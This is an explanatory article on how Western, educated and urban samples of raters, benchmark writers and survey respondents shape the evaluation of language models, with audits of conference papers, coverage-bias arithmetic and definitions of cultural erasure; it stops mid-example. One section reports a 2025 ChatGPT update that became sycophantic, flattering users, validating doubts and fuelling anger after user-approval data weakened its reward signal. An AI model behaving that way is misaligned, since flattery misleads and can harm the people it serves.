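# Cultural erasure in the evaluation of language technology: Western and urban samples and the reinforcement of dominant viewpoints

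## How people are used to test language technology

Language technology is software that processes or produces human language, such as chatbots, machine translation and speech recognition. Developers and researchers evaluate it by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Most scoring schemes depend, directly or indirectly, on people who choose the questions, decide what counts as a correct answer, or judge which of two replies is better. According to a growing literature, these people are mostly Western, well educated and urban, but researchers report the results as if they applied to everyone; language technology therefore comes to favour dominant viewpoints over rural and non-Western ones.

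Most of the debate concerns language models. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A chatbot such as ChatGPT combines one or more of these models with a chat interface and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine this "base model" by training it on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. A computer can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, but for tone, tact, helpfulness or the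 handling of a contested question, developers usually have little to check against except what people say they prefer.

### Where people enter an evaluation

People write the questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems, and writing one means deciding what is worth asking. Those decisions can carry cultural content that nobody intended. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, cite an analysis of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which found that 28% of it requires culturally sensitive knowledge and that allowing for this can change which system ranks higher. The choice of task matters too. Classifying the sentiment of beer reviews is of little use in countries that prohibit alcohol, while mainstream benchmarks often overlook the polishing of English by non-native writers,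 which millions of people need. (Theirs is a position paper, and these last examples are illustrations, not counts.)

People also label data. A rater, someone who labels data or judges a system's outputs, reads a social media post and marks it as hate speech or not, and the label goes into the answer key. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, note that researchers often treat such judgments as "ground truth". That term is fair for marking the nouns in a sentence but much less fair for labelling hate speech. According to a 2024 study that Oh and colleagues cite, raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagree significantly about what hate speech is. A system scored against one country's answer key would lose marks for some verdicts that raters in another would accept.

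The most direct way to use people is to have them rate or compare a system's output. They might score a translation's fluency from one to five, or read two chatbot replies side by side and pick one. People from different cultures use rating scales differently. In research that Oh and colleagues review, Chinese and Japanese respondents preferred the midpoint of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores, so equal averages from two countries need not mean equal satisfaction. Asking people to choose between two replies avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't remove differences of taste, such as many Western readers' stronger preference for concise, linear prose.

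Finally, people answer surveys, and researchers compare a model's answers with theirs. The usual source is the World Values Survey, a long-running survey in which interviewers ask national samples in many countries about their beliefs and values. Researchers give the model the same multiple-choice questions and measure how closely the distribution of its answers resembles that of a given country's respondents. The respondents never see the model and may have answered years before it existed.

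The same problem arises outside questionnaires. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had three models describe street scenes and compared their descriptions of 1,000 of the scenes with captions that people had written for Geograph, a crowdsourced photo archive of Britain and Ireland. The human captions were far more varied than the models', but they all came from contributors to this one archive. Geograph aims to cover every square kilometre of the two islands, so its photos cover the countryside well. We can't infer from this who wrote the captions.

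### How the judgments reach the product

Developers publish little about how they weigh test results and human feedback when they decide on a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually detailed because it covers a release that went wrong. Before launching an update to ChatGPT, the company runs its own test sets and safety checks, has experienced staff talk to the new model, and gives it to a small number of users. It then tallies those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 an update to the model GPT-4o did well on the test sets and trial users liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered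 people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

Users' judgments also influenced the same update during training, when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra source of reward. OpenAI came to believe that this had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode, though not about culture, shows that the approval of a small group of people can settle a release decision despite specialists' doubts, and that the same kind of approval, used as a training signal, can change how a model behaves towards everyone who uses it.

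Records of which answers people preferred are known as preference data. In the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a scoring model to these records and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

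P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If 80% of raters choose A, the fitted difference in score is about 1.4 in A's favour. If 55% choose A, it is about 0.2. The formula does not include who the raters were. A language model that only maximises the score will answer with A in both cases, and the raters who preferred B affect only the size of the difference.

Raters are only one influence on the finished model. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers doesn't require anyone's opinion about style, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that artificially generated data is making post-training less dependent on human labour. Such data may still carry the preferences built into the model that generated it. The make-up of the rater pool should therefore matter least for mathematics and code, and most where a good answer depends on taste, manners and values.

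### Target population, sampling frame and sample

Survey statisticians distinguish between the people they want to know about and the people they ask. The target population is everyone a result is meant to apply to. The sampling frame is the list or channel from which participants can be drawn, and the sample is the people who take part. According to the UN Statistics Division's (2023) handbook for statistical offices, a survey begins with a conceptual target population and turns it into a frame, which in principle should cover every member exactly once. In practice, frames fall short even in official statistics. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the high cost of collecting data in some remote areas as one reason for leaving out part of a target population.

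In language technology, the sampling frame is often a website. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants. The study was meant to simulate students preparing for an exam, so the target population was those students and the sampling frame was Prolific's members. The authors report that the pool leans towards a different level of education in each language, and that they tried to balance the samples but found too few Chinese participants to do so at scale. Many participants were also experienced at evaluating AI and had an incentive to pay attention that a real student might lack. The authors therefore decline to call their groups representative of each language's speakers or of actual users.

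Coverage bias is the error that arises when a sampling frame leaves out part of the target population. For an average, such as the share of people who find an answer acceptable, it equals the share of the population missing from the frame multiplied by the difference between the averages for those inside and outside it. The bias is zero if the two groups would give the same answers on average, however lopsided the frame. Otherwise, recruiting more people through the same channel, such as Prolific, does not reduce it.

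### WEIRD, urban and rural

The best-known term for a narrow sample, WEIRD, comes from psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used it in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to describe people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. They objected that researchers published findings from these samples as facts about people in general.

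In their review, Henrich and colleagues collected cases where wider samples had given different results, including for some supposedly basic abilities. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion. Henrich and colleagues still expected people to have much in common, but argued that researchers cannot tell from a database of WEIRD subjects where the similarities stop.

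Henrich and colleagues' acronym, WEIRD, has no term for urban, although one of their examples depends on whether children live in cities. Psychologists working with children in American cities had concluded that before the age of seven children reason about living things by analogy with humans. When other researchers tested children in rural Native American communities in Wisconsin and among the Yukatek Maya of Mexico, they did not find the patterns behind that conclusion. Henrich and colleagues attribute the difference to city children's limited experience of nature. That is plausible, but as they describe the comparison, the groups differed in culture as well as place of residence, so it does not show how much of the difference is due to living in a city.

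Countries define "urban" differently. Wilmoth (2025), director of the UN's Population Division, says in *Launch of World Urbanization Prospects 2025* that the minimum size of an urban settlement ranges from as little as 200 inhabitants in some countries to 50,000 in others. To allow comparison, the UN Statistical Commission endorsed a common method in 2020, the Degree of Urbanisation, which divides territory into one-kilometre squares and sorts them by population. The table gives the method's three classes and their shares of world population for 2025, from *World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) published that November.

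| Class | Criterion | Share of world population, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| City | adjoining squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants per km² and at least 50,000 in total | 45% |
| Town or semi-dense area | at least 300 inhabitants per km² and at least 5,000 in total, outside cities | 36% |
| Rural area | everything else | 19% |

This method counts the first two rows together as urban, or 81%. Adding up national definitions gives only 58%, mainly because many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia count as rural what the common method counts as towns. Láng-Ritter and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that the underlying population maps systematically undercount rural people, which UN DESA disputes. The paper tested the maps on land that dams later flooded, and the maps by design place nobody on land that is under water today.

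The definition of "rural" affects how much leaving out rural people distorts a global estimate. Suppose rural people would approve of some chatbot answer 20 percentage points less often than everyone else, and a sampling frame contains no rural people. The estimate for the whole world is then 3.8 points too high if 19% of people count as rural, and 8.4 points too high if 42% do. The estimate for rural people themselves is 20 points too high under either definition, so a global average can be nearly right and still hide a large error about the people left out.

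Western populations are not always more urban than others, either. According to UN DESA, the two largest cities in the world are Jakarta and Dhaka, while in France, Poland and Romania more people live in rural areas than in either cities or towns. A company that replaced half its American raters with graduates from Jakarta would make its pool much less Western and quite possibly more urban.

### The claim in four steps

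Dev and Qadri (2024) argue in *Geo-Cultural Representation and Inclusion in Language Technologies* that the cultural identity of raters plays a key part in what counts as ground truth for models. They say that evaluations focus mostly on Western perspectives, that harms in other parts of the world go unchecked, and that the people there risk "further marginalizations or erasure". Extended to include rural people, the argument has four steps.

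1. **The samples are narrow.** The people who write questions, label data, rate outputs and answer surveys come disproportionately from Western, educated and urban populations. This is a matter of counting, and partial counts exist: *Should LLMs be WEIRD? (2025)*, for one, cites audits of two computing conferences in which 73% and 84% of papers focused on Western populations.

2. **The people left out would judge differently.** Without this step the first is harmless, because coverage bias vanishes when the two groups agree. The answer will vary by task. Disagreement over what counts as hate speech is well documented, and disagreement over long division is not to be expected.

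3. **The results shape systems.** Evaluation has to affect what developers release or how they train it. The GPT-4o episode shows that it can. How far the views of a particular group of raters carry through to a finished model is a harder question, given everything else that goes into training.

4. **The outcome is erasure and the strengthening of dominant views.** Qadri and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, divide erasure into omission and simplification, and any such charge presupposes a better alternative, a point that *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) draws out. The two halves of this step need separate evidence. A chatbot could leave out a farming community's customs without moving anyone closer to a dominant outlook, and it could describe those customs accurately and at length while still treating the views of the metropolitan middle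 class as the neutral ones.

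## How Western, educated and urban the participants are

Researchers have mostly tested the first step of the claim by taking several years of papers from one conference and noting where each study's participants lived. Three such audits cover fields of computing related to language technology, and their newest data are from 2022. The audits count different kinds of people, so their headline percentages are not directly comparable.

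### Three conferences, 2016–2022

In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) reviewed all 3,269 papers from five years of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of these, 2,768 reported a study of people, but only 1,076 (39%) named the participants' country or gave enough detail to infer it. Those papers contained 1,507 national samples. Western countries, which have under 12% of the world's population, supplied 1,102 (73%) of them. The Western share fell from 84% in 2016 to 70% in 2020. The samples included no one from 102 of the world's 195 countries.

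The participants' country is unknown for 61% of the 2,768 papers, so the share that used only Western participants is uncertain. Of the 1,076 papers with a known country, 817 used only Western participants. The share across all 2,768 would be 30% if none of the other papers did so, and 91% if all of them did. The true figure is probably well towards the upper end of this range, because Linxen and colleagues found that authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States.

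The higher figure, 84%, comes from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI systems. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) started with 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 108 of these, everyone was from a Western country, and 63% of the 128 used data only from Americans. But 90 of the 128 relied entirely on existing datasets, such as Adult Income, which draws on a national survey, and COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending. The audit counted a dataset each time a paper used it. The people in those datasets never judged a system's output, so the 84% describes whose data fairness researchers study and is weak evidence about raters. Samples were slightly less Western in papers based on newly collected data, such as interviews or surveys, but the difference was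 not statistically significant.

The third audit produced a much lower number. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, examined 420 papers from a conference on social media research, again from 2018 to 2022, and classed 37% as exclusively Western. Here the "participants" are mostly users whose posts somebody collected. In 181 of the papers the authors had not said where the users lived, and the auditors filled the gap with figures on how widely each country uses the platform in question. A Twitter dataset of unknown origin thereby becomes a worldwide sample. If all 181 papers ended up outside the exclusively Western group, as this method would normally ensure, then 157 of the remaining 239 papers were exclusively Western, or about 66%. (To extract the data, the auditors hired 188 people through Prolific, all of whom had to live in one of six English-speaking countries.)

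| Conference | Papers counted | Only Western | Mixed | Only non-Western | Whom the audit mostly counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI, 2016–2020 | 1,076 | 76% | 6% | 18% | people who took part in studies |
| FAccT, 2018–2022 | 128 | 84% | 9% | 7% | people in ready-made datasets |
| ICWSM, 2018–2022 | 420 | 37% | 50% | 12% | social media users |

Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction*, still cite all three audits as evidence that computing research concentrates on WEIRD settings, four years after the last of the audited papers appeared. Their own study suggests that where researchers work is one reason for this pattern. They held focus groups with 16 researchers who work on the Global South, and 14 of the 16 were at institutions in North America or Europe. At CHI, 81% of the papers with a known country studied people in a country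 where at least one author worked.

Newer counts cover narrower fields, and their results are mixed. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies that apply language processing to students' comments on their teachers. The reviewers could establish the country for only 200 of them, of which China accounted for 35 and the United States for 31. Most of the studies whose scope was clear drew on a single institution. It seems that a field can become much less Western while its participants are still students.

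A narrow sample becomes a problem when researchers generalize beyond it. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, in which people were shown an AI system's explanations of its decisions. Most had sampled only Western populations and drawn conclusions about people in general. The paper points out that researchers may instead study one population and confine their conclusions to it.

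### What the WEIRD label hides

The audits classify countries as Western or non-Western, following a scheme from Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations* but also counting every member of the European Union as Western. One objection is that the non-Western countries have little in common, yet a sample from Seoul and one from a village in Niger would count equally as progress. At CHI, 85 of the 405 non-Western samples came from Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan and South Korea, all of which meet the other four WEIRD criteria.

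The WEIRD label also hides differences within the West. Linxen and colleagues acknowledge that many people in Western countries have neither a high income nor much education, and that the framework ignores class and race. Peters and Carman warn that WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups are each varied, are not always clearly distinct, and should not be treated as real kinds of people. They still use the terms because psychologists have found some reliable average differences between the two groups.

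The audits also measure how educated, industrialized, rich and democratic participants are largely by national averages, which can misdescribe individuals. A software engineer in Bangalore is counted as coming from a country with few years of schooling, and a farm worker in Mississippi who left school at fifteen as coming from a highly educated one. The measures do not always rise together, either. Septiandri and colleagues found FAccT more Western than CHI, but the rank correlation between a country's average schooling and its representation was lower at FAccT (0.31) than at CHI (0.46), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

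These objections are strong reasons not to describe individuals as WEIRD. They weaken the 73% figure less, because it is only a count of countries. For education, the CHI papers provide data on the participants themselves. In the 667 papers that described schooling in enough detail to classify, about 70% of participants were at university or had finished it, and about one in 500 had no more than primary education. The average person in the world has 8.4 years of schooling. "Educated" is therefore the best supported of the three traits as a description of individuals, although three-quarters of the CHI studies of people gave too little detail to be counted.

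### What language researchers say about their raters

The closest thing to direct evidence on language technology is the 2026 audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues. They searched the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics, from 2018 to 2025, for papers that mentioned terms such as "human evaluation" or "crowdworker". They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fill in a form with 26 categories for every annotation task in each paper. An annotation task is any job in which people label, rate or write material under one set of instructions. This gave 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. To check the method, the team coded 72 tasks by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. The model matched the settled answers 80% of the time, about as often as two human coders had matched each other (79%).

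The audit is a count of what papers disclose, and they disclose logistics far more readily than people. Authors said how they had recruited raters for 90% of tasks and how many items the raters had handled for 86%. For the raters' own traits the rates are much lower:

| Trait | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
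| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The audit's 26 categories include country of residence but not urban or rural residence, so it cannot show how often anyone records the latter. Over the whole period, the papers gave a country of residence for 371 of the 2,667 tasks, or 14%. That count is generous, because the model was instructed to accept indirect hints, such as a mention that the raters taught at an American university.

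The figure for education needs even more caution, because the model had instructions to mark education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. Expert raters did 855 of the tasks. If the model followed the rule throughout, papers gave the education of raters in only 209 of the other 1,812 tasks, about 12%. Part of the apparent rise from 22% to 47% therefore reflects a change in who does the work. Between the two periods, the share of tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 47% to 25%, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students, colleagues and hired experts, rose from 32% to 53%. Authors did about another 10% in the later period. These figures don't measure the raters' schooling directly, but a move from crowdworkers to students and experts probably did not make the pool less educated.

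Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that researchers may have collected details about their raters without reporting them. They also expect their reporting rates to be on the high side, because a keyword search favours papers that give human judgments some prominence. They found that papers in which people judge a model's output document their raters less well than papers that build a dataset, and that a responsible research checklist introduced in 2022 brought no substantial immediate improvement. For roughly six tasks in seven, the papers don't report which country the raters lived in, let alone whether they were typical of it.

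### Benchmarks and preference data

A few benchmarks matter more than most papers because developers report scores on them for model after model. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) selected 30 benchmarks by how often researchers cited them and how often they appeared in the reports on leading language models. All but one were in English only. Half had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People had written or labelled material for 29 of them, and for 17 of those the benchmark's creators gave no demographic information about these people. Where the creators did name a country or region, it was the United States, Canada or North America. The selection dates from September 2024, and developers have since moved on to harder tests, so it represents earlier benchmarks better than current ones.

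Preference data, by contrast, may come mostly from people outside the West. According to *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), technology companies often recruit the workers who give this feedback from the Global South. To imitate this practice, the study used Prolific to recruit 400 people from poorer countries where English is an official language or commonly used. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The participants' average age was 30.

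This evidence fits least well with the first step of the argument as critics usually state it. If much of the feedback that shapes chatbots comes from Africa and Asia, "the raters are Western" is false for one of the most influential kinds of human judgment. But "often" doesn't specify how much of the feedback comes from there, and a rater's nationality doesn't settle whose standards the rater applies. Kraft and colleagues cite research showing that the clients of crowdwork firms tend to build their own view of the world into the labels they commission. A worker in Nairobi who follows a rulebook from San Francisco, and who loses pay for departing from it, may supply much the same labels as a worker in San Francisco would. In that case the instructions would be Western even though the raters were not, and counting raters by nationality would not show this.

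### From countries to cities

None of these audits counts urban and rural participants, and the claim that samples are urban is an inference from how researchers recruit. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), a study of whether models and people agree about which texts are private, recruited participants on Prolific. They had to be fluent in English, hold at least a high-school diploma, and have completed at least 50 earlier surveys with an approval rating of 95% or more. The 677 valid responses came from 45 countries on six continents. The sample is diverse by the standards of the conference audits, but everyone in it had regular internet access, a good command of English and a record of online work.

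Such conditions compound. Take an imaginary country, half rural and half urban, where 80% of city people and 60% of country people are online. Suppose that 20% of the urban internet users are fluent in English and 10% of the rural ones, and that among those who remain, 80% and 60% have finished secondary school. Each condition multiplies the ratio of rural to urban candidates by the ratio of their pass rates:

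1 × (60/80) × (10/20) × (60/80) ≈ 0.28

Rural people make up half of the population but only 22% of those who qualify, even though none of the rules is about where people live. The language requirement lowers the rural share the most, and tests in a national standard language can also lower it where rural people mainly speak another language. Written tasks also exclude people who can't read. Recruitment on campus, the main alternative to the online marketplaces, replaces these filters with a stricter one, since it reaches only people who have gone to university and live near it, at least in term time.

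The same reasoning is weaker in rich countries, where nearly everyone can read and most villages have the internet. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes an experiment restricted to native English speakers living in Britain, the United States, Australia or New Zealand, because the test questions were in English. *StereoTales* (2026), a project on stereotypes in many languages, had 247 human participants, all living in the United Kingdom and about 90% of them White. Both samples are narrow by country, but neither restriction excludes people who live in villages, and paid work that can be done from home might attract those with few other jobs nearby. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports the age, country and education of 109 surveyed chatbot users. Over half lived in Britain or the United States, and most had a tertiary qualification. An urban skew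 is therefore most plausible among participants from poorer countries with large rural populations, where it would also matter most for the claim, but its size is unknown there too.

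## What cultural erasure means and how to tell it apart from other harms

Counting the people included in an evaluation shows who is missing. Calling their absence cultural erasure adds a moral judgment, and researchers have used the term in different ways. The idea came to language technology from the study of newspapers and television.

### From television to language models

Gaye Tuchman's *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978) reviewed research on how American media portrayed women. Tuchman took the phrase "symbolic annihilation" from George Gerbner, a communications researcher who held that appearing in fiction signifies social existence and that absence signifies the opposite. She applied the phrase to trivialization and condemnation as well as absence. Studies from 1954 to 1975 had found about two men on television for every woman, although women made up 51%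 of the population and well over 40% of the labour force. Working women were more likely than housewives to be villains, and male colleagues continually had to rescue the heroine of a police series.

Tuchman did not think anyone had planned this. Television companies wanted large audiences, so they made programmes that fitted dominant American values, and many of the people who made them took those values for granted. Commerce did not fully explain the pattern, because public television portrayed women in much the same way.

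According to Rosalind Gill's essay *Gender*, scholars were confident of such verdicts in the 1970s but had largely lost that confidence by the late 1980s, partly because media content had become more varied. Many also came to doubt that media simply transmit a fixed meaning to an audience. This doubt applies to chatbots too, because counting who appears in their answers doesn't establish what readers conclude from those answers.

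Qadri and colleagues cite Tuchman in adapting the idea to language models. They use "omission" to mean that a culture does not appear, and "simplification" to mean that it appears only one-dimensionally. Neither term quite covers what Tuchman calls condemnation, which is closer to what Corvi, Washington and colleagues call demeaning in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025).

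### A definition in six parts

Yu Lu Liu and colleagues wrote *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* because they found most existing definitions either too broad to apply or tied to one setting. They define erasure as a loss of emphasis compared with some better alternative, meaning one that does less to continue an undesirable pattern, usually a social or historical injustice. Anyone who claims erasure has to specify six components. The table shows them with the paper's main example, in which a system summarises a news article about a police shooting.

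| Component | What the critic must specify | In the police-shooting example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | who or what loses emphasis | the part that police officers played in the death |
| Object of analysis | where the loss occurs | the system's summary: "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" |
| Background conditions | the patterns that ought not to continue | a habit in the news media of playing down deadly force by the police |
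| Base knowledge | the information that the object should reflect | the news article |
| Alternative | a version that reflects the same information and does less to continue the pattern | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | how the observed version differs from the alternative | the wording obscures who did the shooting |

A critic can fill in the table in any order. Someone who starts out only disliking the summary might write a better sentence, work out what changed, and then look for a reason the change matters. Research on crime reporting provides one. Another critic might already know that research and look for the same phrasing in automatic summaries. The target can also differ from the people harmed. Here, the wording de-emphasises the police, but the harm falls on others.

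Base knowledge limits what a critic can fairly demand of a system. If the article had not said who fired, nobody could fault the summary for leaving it out. This limit is harder to set for a general-purpose chatbot. Liu and colleagues point out that users may expect a system trained only on English text to cover non-Western traditions described in other languages, in which case leaving them out could still count as erasure.

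Background conditions, such as an unjust pattern that the omission continues, turn an omission into erasure. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news story about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed foreign tourists. The article gave the nationalities of several victims and described the suspects as southern European, but an automatic summary left out all of these details. The omission has a target, a loss of emphasis and an obvious alternative. But Liu and colleagues could not identify an unjust pattern that the summary continued, so they declined to call it erasure. They were not even sure that including the nationalities would improve the summary.

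Researchers usually look for erasure in large numbers of outputs, but the definition can also apply to a single output. When asked for three female researchers in deep learning, the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude each included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Liu and colleagues count this as erasure of the women he displaced, given the history of discrimination against women in science. They found no comparable pattern that would make it erasure of Bengio's own gender.

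The definition doesn't specify which historical patterns are unjust, so two people with different views of a country's past could both apply it correctly and reach opposite conclusions, though they would know which component they disagreed about. The alternative can also be hard to identify. Liu and colleagues discuss work by Mollema, who observes that when people ask ChatGPT what gives life to the body, its answers don't mention concepts from the Akan tradition of West Africa. Mollema doesn't want the chatbot to give Akan answers by default, and it is unclear what it should say.

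Corvi and colleagues define an erasing statement more narrowly, as one that presents a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. An example is "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing." Their definition therefore covers only social groups. Liu and colleagues also include languages, topics, histories and perspectives, so their definition is easier to apply to people's judgments of a chatbot.

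### Omission and simplification in descriptions of cities

Qadri and colleagues tested for simplification by having PaLM, a Google language model, describe 50 large cities around the world. They collected ten answers to each of five prompts per city, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Eleven professional raters in India then marked themes such as culture, economy, history or social issues. Three of them read each description, and a theme counted as present if at least two marked it.

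Raters found the culture theme in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities, significantly less often than for Europe, North America or Latin America, and the economy theme in 20.0%, significantly more often than for any other continent. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest culture scores were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten with the highest economy scores. Qadri and colleagues connect this with a long Western habit of presenting the global North as a place of civilisation and the South as a place for development.

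These differences are relative, since culture came up slightly more often than the economy even in the African descriptions. The 21.4% is also oddly low, because one of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture. If raters had marked culture in every answer to that prompt, it alone would have produced 20%, leaving the theme in fewer than 2% of the answers to the other four. Either those answers hardly mentioned culture or the raters missed some of it. Qadri and colleagues collected no demographic data on their raters and concede that the raters may not have known enough about so many places to judge well.

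To test for omission, they asked PaLM 2, a later model, which city to visit for each of seven travel interests, including art, museums, history and a spiritual journey. With four chatbot setups and ten answers per combination, this gave 280 answers. None of them named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western Europe and Eastern Asia in 41% each.

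The answers also left out most places in the favoured regions. Northern Europe appeared in 28% of answers, and every mention was of London. Paris accounted for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. Southern Asia was well represented only in answers about spiritual experiences, so a region can be simplified even when it is not omitted.

Qadri and colleagues studied cities because lists of cities are comparable across the world, whereas countries record ethnicity differently or not at all. They treated cities as stand-ins for the communities and cultures around them, so neither of their measurements covered rural life. A village could not be the subject of a description or a correct answer to "Which city should I visit?" A model might describe Karachi in rich detail but be unable to describe the villages of Sindh, the province around it, and neither measurement would detect this.

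Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, that Qadri and colleagues never say what a better set of answers would look like. Liu and colleagues had to infer this from the measurements, and for the descriptions they guessed that it meant an equal amount of information about culture for every country. Another possible standard is whatever the residents of Luanda or Lagos would want strangers to know, which might well include the port and the oil industry. For travel advice, a short answer must also leave out nearly every city on Earth. Omitting eight regions entirely looks bad under most standards, but whether 3% is too low for Northern Africa depends on whether the right share follows population, the number of museums, or the traveller's budget and starting point.

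*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, concludes that simple measures alone cannot capture cultural representation, and calls for more interpretive methods and a wider range of expertise. Theme counts are simple measures that can reveal a pattern, but judging whether a portrait of a city is shallow takes someone who knows the city.

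PaLM and PaLM 2 are now old models, but newer audits suggest that the unevenness persists. *The silicon gaze* (2026) uses 20.3 million queries to map biases in how ChatGPT represents countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. Digital Watch's *Why AI systems privilege Western perspectives* reports that the answers, which were in English and came from the model 4o-mini, consistently favoured wealthy Western nations. According to research reviewed in *Web search in Latin America* (2026), models also suggest fewer places, in less detail, when people ask for travel advice about poorer countries.

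Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, examined omission at a finer scale. They collected restaurant recommendations from five models for 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. Even when the models had to choose from a fixed list of real restaurants, 41.5% of the restaurants never received a recommendation, and all five models overlooked nearly a fifth. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since the names were on the list. This isn't yet evidence of erasure, because any recommendation leaves some restaurants out. A critic would have to show that the neglected restaurants belonged to people whom, for example, guidebooks and lenders had already neglected. This study, too, covers only urban areas.

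*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) says that researchers have no systematic way to tell which cultures are most prone to erasure or to predict erasure before a system is released.

### Neighbouring harms

Under-representation is a shortfall in numbers. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that the universities recommended by three language models covered between 17.4% and 48% of the world's countries. Whether this amounts to erasure depends on the alternative and the background conditions. In the travel study by Qadri and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand appeared in 2.9% of the answers, exactly as often as Northern Africa. The shortfalls look alike, but calling them erasure would require a history of neglect or misrepresentation, and Sydney has much less of that history than Algiers.

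Stereotyping attaches a fixed trait to a group. Corvi and colleagues define it as treating the members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, with the trait marking who really belongs. In a small exploratory study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots for stories about characters whose names suggested a race and gender. Black characters faced hardship, while white characters acted with agency. The stories include Black characters, so the problem isn't omission. But stereotyping often involves simplification, because giving every member of a group the same troubles hides the variety among them.

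Poorer service is a difference in how well a system works for different people or places. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested how well models could reconstruct journeys from incomplete data, and found differences of up to 50% between regions, for example between Africa and North America. A driver in Nairobi who receives a worse route is poorly served even if the model represents Kenyan culture perfectly. The two harms can occur together. Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that works better for speakers of mainstream American English than for speakers of African American Language. Such a system denies the second group a benefit and also treats their way of speaking as illegitimate.

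Homogenisation is a loss of variety. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) describes a language model in effect converting a user's Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, into Modern Standard Arabic. Darija is the less prestigious of the two, so a charge of erasure is plausible, as it may be when writing tools remove cultural markers from people's English. But homogenisation can also affect everyone alike. If a chatbot made all office emails equally bland, including those of London bankers, emails would be less varied, but nobody would have a strong claim that they had been erased.

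### When the evaluation leaves people out

All of these examples concern what a system produces, while the complaint about Western and urban raters is about how people judge it. Liu and colleagues accept that the processes of designing and deploying a system can also be analysed, and they mention the selection and labelling of training data. But they studied only outputs, so applying their definition to an evaluation extends it.

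Suppose a government plans to offer a chatbot to the whole country. The people who rate its answers are all university graduates who live in cities. They approve of 90% of the answers, and the government announces that the public finds the chatbot helpful.

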